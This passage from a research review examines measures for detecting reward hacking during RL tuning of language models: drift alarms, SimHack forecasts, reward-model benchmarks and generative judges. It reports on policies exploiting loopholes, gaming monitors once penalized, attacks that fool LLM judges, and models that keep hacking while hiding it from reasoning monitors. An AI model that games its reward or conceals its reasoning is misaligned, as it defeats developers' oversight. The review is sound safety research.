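A developer who uses a measure as an alarm must choose the level that triggers it. If they choose it after seeing where true reward fell, almost any rising measure will look good. A fair test sets the level on some training runs and applies it unchanged to others. It also counts runs rather than checkpoints, because checkpoints from one run share a reward model and a random seed. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) counts by run when it reports the share of training seeds that end up hacking under each defense. Many runs are needed, since even an alarm that misses a quarter of failures could plausibly catch ten out of ten.

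A drift measure also has to give better warning than the step count. If true reward peaks near step 400 in every test run, any measure that climbs steadily will cross some level around then, but so will the step count, which requires no extra computation. A drift measure is worth computing only if it crosses its warning threshold sooner in runs that peak sooner. It should also do better than KL, which many developers already log.

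False alarms add up over a run. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and a run has 30 independent checks, the alarm goes off at least once in 26% of sound runs. The test therefore needs some runs like Drift A, where the policy changes a lot but true reward doesn't fall.

Finally, the alarm has to leave time to act. In Sahoo and Shenk's legal-reasoning run, accuracy on held-out questions had already fallen by a third at step 45, when the logged KL was still only 0.007. (If the log averages over tokens, that could mean up to 1.9 nats for a full-length response.)

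### The evidence so far

The table compares the evidence from earlier sections with these standards.

| Measure | What was shown | What was not |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (Gao and colleagues) | A best-of-n curve chosen on data up to 6 nats predicted results up to 10 | When true reward will peak under a new training recipe |
| Class-relative coefficient (Zhan and colleagues) | A bound on error if the true reward is in the class | Any use as an alarm during tuning |
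| Wasserstein distance (Na and colleagues) | A correlation of 0.917 with the KL penalty | Earlier warning than KL |
| Outlier share, MOP (Miao and colleagues) | A sharp rise in runs whose responses got worse | False alarms on harmless drift |
| Last-layer uncertainty (Zhang and colleagues) | A rise as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened | An advantage over KL or step count |
| Ensemble disagreement (Coste and colleagues) | Up to a threefold rise in variance as the policy drifted | Detection of errors that all members share |
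| Ranking accuracy on the policy's own outputs (*D2PO*) | A fall during training on most tasks | An alarm level tested on other runs |
| Rolling correlation with true reward (Sahoo and Shenk) | A value near zero in a run that failed | A fall from a good starting value |

Most of these results show that a measure changes in runs that go wrong, but they give much less evidence about whether it changes beforehand. *Pessimism's Paradox* even reported the most damage for the policy closest to the average of the training data, but its damage measure was unreliable.

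Wang and colleagues' survey includes a table of detection methods for every stage of a model's lifecycle. Those used during training include KL, tests of how the reward model reacts to altered responses, and checks for a drop in the size of the policy's final-layer activations. The table compares methods by the access and computation they need and the kind of failure they target. It gives no detection rates or lead times, so it doesn't show which method gives the best warning.

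Activation monitors can detect reward hacking, but the results so far don't show that they warn of it early. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's internal activations as the model writes. The monitor's average score rose with the share of reward-hacking examples in the model's fine-tuning data. For models trained on such examples, its verdicts agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's, with F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms) between 0.76 and 0.96. But these were separate models trained on different mixtures, so the result doesn't show how early the monitor would react during a single training run. Huang, Xia and colleagues' evidence from the policy's hidden states is more limited. Their similarity plot separates eight overoptimized responses from eight normal ones, all of which the policy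 had already written.

### Forecasting when reward hacking takes over

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, come closest to a fair test, although they forecast from labeled behavior instead of a drift measure. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 models on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. In one version, the model could write its own test function and pass by making the tests too easy. In another, it could hard-code the answers to example tests shown in the prompt. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled programs exploit the loophole.

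For each prompt, SimHack keeps three probabilities: that the response is correct, that it is a hack, and that it is something else. It draws a simulated batch of behaviors $B_t$ from these probabilities $S_t$, then updates them:

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t).$$

The first term strengthens or weakens existing tendencies. The second adds new ones, so a rewarded hack on one prompt can make hacking more likely on others. SimHack learns both terms from a few real runs. Repeating the simulation gives a range of likely onset times for hacking under a recipe that nobody has run.

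Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to forecast the median onset for eight unseen recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model. The forecasts were off by 11.3% on average, and their rank correlation with the actual onsets was 0.85. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict the other five gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

Part of that gap comes from splitting only ten runs per recipe in half, because if one half happened to be slow, the other was fast by comparison. With averages instead of medians, predicting one half from the other would give exactly twice the error of predicting it from all ten. A forecast based on all ten runs would therefore have an error of roughly 12%, and SimHack did about that well without using any of them. SimHack's advantage was much smaller for early onsets, which matter most to a developer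 who wants to stop in time. Its loss in predicting the 20th percentile of onset times was 0.079, compared with 0.083 for the five real runs.

The experiments also show why simpler alarms may not transfer. Some policies that hacked more often before training took longer to reach the onset. The onset also varied with the order of prompts, the learning rate, the number of responses per prompt, and chance, so a step limit learned from one training recipe could be badly wrong for another. Initial frequency also didn't reliably predict which behavior would dominate. In the version with visible example tests, clear hard-coding was at first much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that passed the examples, but it eventually dominated.

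Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four prompt orderings. In real training, hacking began on average 96.6% later with these than with four standard orderings. So the forecasts remained reliable when the researchers used them to select orderings, at least when choosing among a small number of designs.

The method needs a known loophole and a program that detects when a response exploits it, so it can't forecast the exploitation of a flaw that nobody has found, which is the usual worry with a learned reward model. True reward may also start falling well before half of the responses are hacks.

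### Distance thresholds outside language models

Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, trained a neural network to imitate a slower program that simulates reactor accidents. The network forecasts 72 hours by feeding its own predictions back in, so it can drift into states unlike its training data. To detect this drift, they averaged the Mahalanobis distance between the predicted states and the training data over each forecast. They set a threshold for this average using 550 scenarios and tested it on another 550.

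Of the new forecasts, 202 passed the threshold and the other 348 went to the full simulator. All 18 failures (forecasts less accurate than always predicting each variable's average) were among those 348. Accepting 202 forecasts at random would have let through about seven failures. A major drawback is that 63% of scenarios still needed the full simulator. Jeong and colleagues also chose how strict to make the threshold after comparing several rules on the same scenarios, so new scenarios might give a worse result.

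The same distance was poor at detecting a different kind of error. A failed forecast had a larger distance than a sound one 89.5% of the time, but for forecasts that got the peak core temperature or the timing of overheating badly wrong, the figure was only 57.9%, where 50% is chance. Across four versions of the network, an average of 8.8% of accepted forecasts had one of these errors. Jeong and colleagues state that a small distance doesn't rule out a large error. A wrong forecast can stay close to familiar states, and averaging over time can hide a short excursion.

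Moletta, Welle and colleagues (2025) report a similar result for robot control in *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*. They used Mahalanobis distance to measure how far a robot's camera images and position were from those in its training demonstrations as it scooped rice from one bowl to another. In one trial, the weakest policy's distance peaked at about 160 when the spoon left the target bowl and the robot got stuck. Two stronger policies started near 40 and mostly stayed much lower.

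But the distance didn't separate the two strong policies, which had similar distance profiles even though one moved 49.2 grams of rice on average and the other 41.0. Both profiles also peaked near the end of the trial, probably because the robot stopped abruptly and shook the camera. These peaks are false alarms, which a test with only failing runs would miss. The weak policy's peak came as the robot was failing, so it is better evidence that the distance detects failure than that it gives warning. Comparisons between policies are only rough, because Moletta and colleagues computed each policy's distances from its own network's features.

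### Benchmark accuracy as a predictor

Developers can measure a reward model's benchmark accuracy before tuning begins. If it predicted overoptimization, it would give the earliest warning of all. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested this with 14 reward models on math problems. They used best-of-n with up to 1,024 responses and fitted curves to true reward, $f$, and proxy reward, $g$, as functions of $d$, the square root of KL. Their degree of overoptimization is the area between the curves divided by the area under the true-reward curve:

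$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(d)-g(d)|\,\mathrm{d}d}{\int_0^k f(d)\,\mathrm{d}d},$$

where $k$ is the end of the tested range. Measuring $\gamma$ for one reward model took over 500,000 model calls, so they looked for a cheap benchmark that predicts it. The table shows the share of variation in $\gamma$ that accuracy on five of their 16 benchmark designs explained, with correct final answers as the true reward.

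| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Mistral-based policy | Llama 3 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from GPT-4 before RLHF | 3% | 1% |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from GPT-4 before RLHF | 18% | 12% |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | 82% | 60% |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from random models | 94% | 80% |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | 94% | 84% |

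The math section of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, uses the first design. Its human solutions averaged 219 tokens, about half the length of the machine-written ones, so a reward model could often pick the right solution by length without checking the math. Comparing answers from many models removes much of this shortcut and is closer to what a reward model scores during tuning.

The best predictor of $\gamma$ was not the best predictor of PPO results. One design explained close to 90% of the variation in overoptimization but 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained more than 83% of the variation in PPO results. Some of the highest figures may reflect luck, because there were 16 designs and only 14 reward models. Kim and colleagues also tested their approach on code and safety with nine reward models. It beat existing benchmarks on code, but on safety the linear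 relationship wasn't statistically significant.

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, also found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's ordinary accuracy and the tuned policy's performance. They add in their conference slides that reward models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in overoptimization. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, observe that progress in evaluating reward models has not brought equal progress in how well they work in use.

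New benchmarks often outperform existing ones in the papers that introduce them. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports tuning a Llama-based policy against 17 reward models. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its benchmark correlates more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks do. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines several tasks that take little compute to predict performance after tuning. Independent tests on new reward models would be stronger evidence for all three.

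Shang and colleagues tried to make accuracy a better measure by taking the policy into account. Their version ignores a ranking mistake if every rejected response scores below the policy's current average, because training would not raise the probability of such responses. This usually improved the correlation with true-reward gains, but it stayed weak. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

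Even a good benchmark would mainly help a developer choose a reward model. Its score stays the same throughout a training run, so it can't show when to stop.

### Judges that explain their verdicts

Some developers replace the scoring model with a generative reward model, a language model that writes a rationale before giving its verdict and can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *R-Align* (2026) compares ordinary accuracy with a fidelity score that also takes the rationale into account. On HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, the performance of the tuned policies had a correlation of 0.366 with accuracy and 0.947 with the fidelity score. The accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, which left little variation to predict from. Still, the fidelity score did about as well on two other benchmarks.

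This result suggests that a judge's reasons help predict how reliable it will remain. It doesn't show that the reasons stay sound as the policy drifts, because the fidelity score comes from a fixed set of responses. To use the score as a warning, a developer would have to keep checking the judge's reasons on the policy's latest outputs, which would require new judgments each time.

The evidence is clearer that judges can fail on unusual text. Wang and colleagues describe attacks that search for wording to insert into an answer so that a language-model judge picks it regardless of quality. Because attackers produced that text deliberately, these studies show that such outputs exist but not how often ordinary tuning finds them. Wang and colleagues also describe an evaluator stress test that developers can run during training. It makes small changes to the policy's outputs, some to the formatting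 and some that make the content worse, and compares how much each kind moves the score. If the formatting changes move the score more, recent gains in proxy reward are suspect.

### Training against the measure

If a drift measure is added to the reward as a penalty, training rewards the policy for exploiting any error in the measure, as well as errors in the reward model. Developers may still be tempted to use it this way because they would rather prevent drift than detect it.

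*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) gives an early example from simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon. The learned reward ranked 97.6% of test pairs correctly, but it favored reducing the signed distance to the mouth, so moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head scored even better. The policy trained on it succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward. Accuracy was not a reliable guide here either, since in some experiments a reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse policy than one with 98.5%.

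Tien and colleagues then measured drift by training a discriminator to tell the states and actions in the reward model's data from those the policy reached, and using it to estimate the KL divergence in both directions. The sum of the two estimates was usually larger for faulty rewards. In the feeding task, it was 4.7 when the reward model had all the relevant information, 13.2 when the preferences were noisy, and 45.7 when some of the information was hidden. There were exceptions, including a robot-arm task where noisy preferences gave a slightly smaller shift than clean ones.

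Tien and colleagues then subtracted the estimated shift from the reward, trying four penalty strengths from 0.01 to 10. None helped, and performance got worse. They attribute this to the policy exploiting the discriminator as well as the learned reward. They had trained the discriminator beforehand and did not update it, so it was never trained on the new behavior that the penalty encouraged.

Some other penalties did help. A language model's KL penalty is computed directly from token probabilities, so the policy has no learned estimate to exploit. Laidlaw and colleagues also used a discriminator, but kept training it alongside the policy, and their penalties improved true reward. Freezing can't be the whole explanation, though, because Coste and colleagues' ensembles and Miao and colleagues' feature distance also stayed fixed during tuning, and penalties based on them reduced overoptimization.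 Those language models started out competent and may have stayed closer to familiar behavior than Tien and colleagues' robots, which learned their tasks during training.

Penalizing a policy on a measure makes that measure less useful as a warning, even when the penalty helps. A low reading may then mean that the policy has stayed safe, or that it has found errors the measure doesn't detect. Wong and colleagues allow for this by classing a run as reward hacking if more responses exploit the loophole than solve the problem, or if accuracy falls below half the starting model's rate. In some setups, accuracy fell this far in models trained against a monitor, which Wong and colleagues treat as gaming the monitor.

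The policy can also learn to hide evidence of hacking from a monitor that reads its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which such a monitor detected hacking well until its verdicts became part of the reward. Some models then kept hacking but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. A developer who uses one measure as a penalty in training therefore needs another that is kept out of training, such as fresh judgments on a random sample of outputs.
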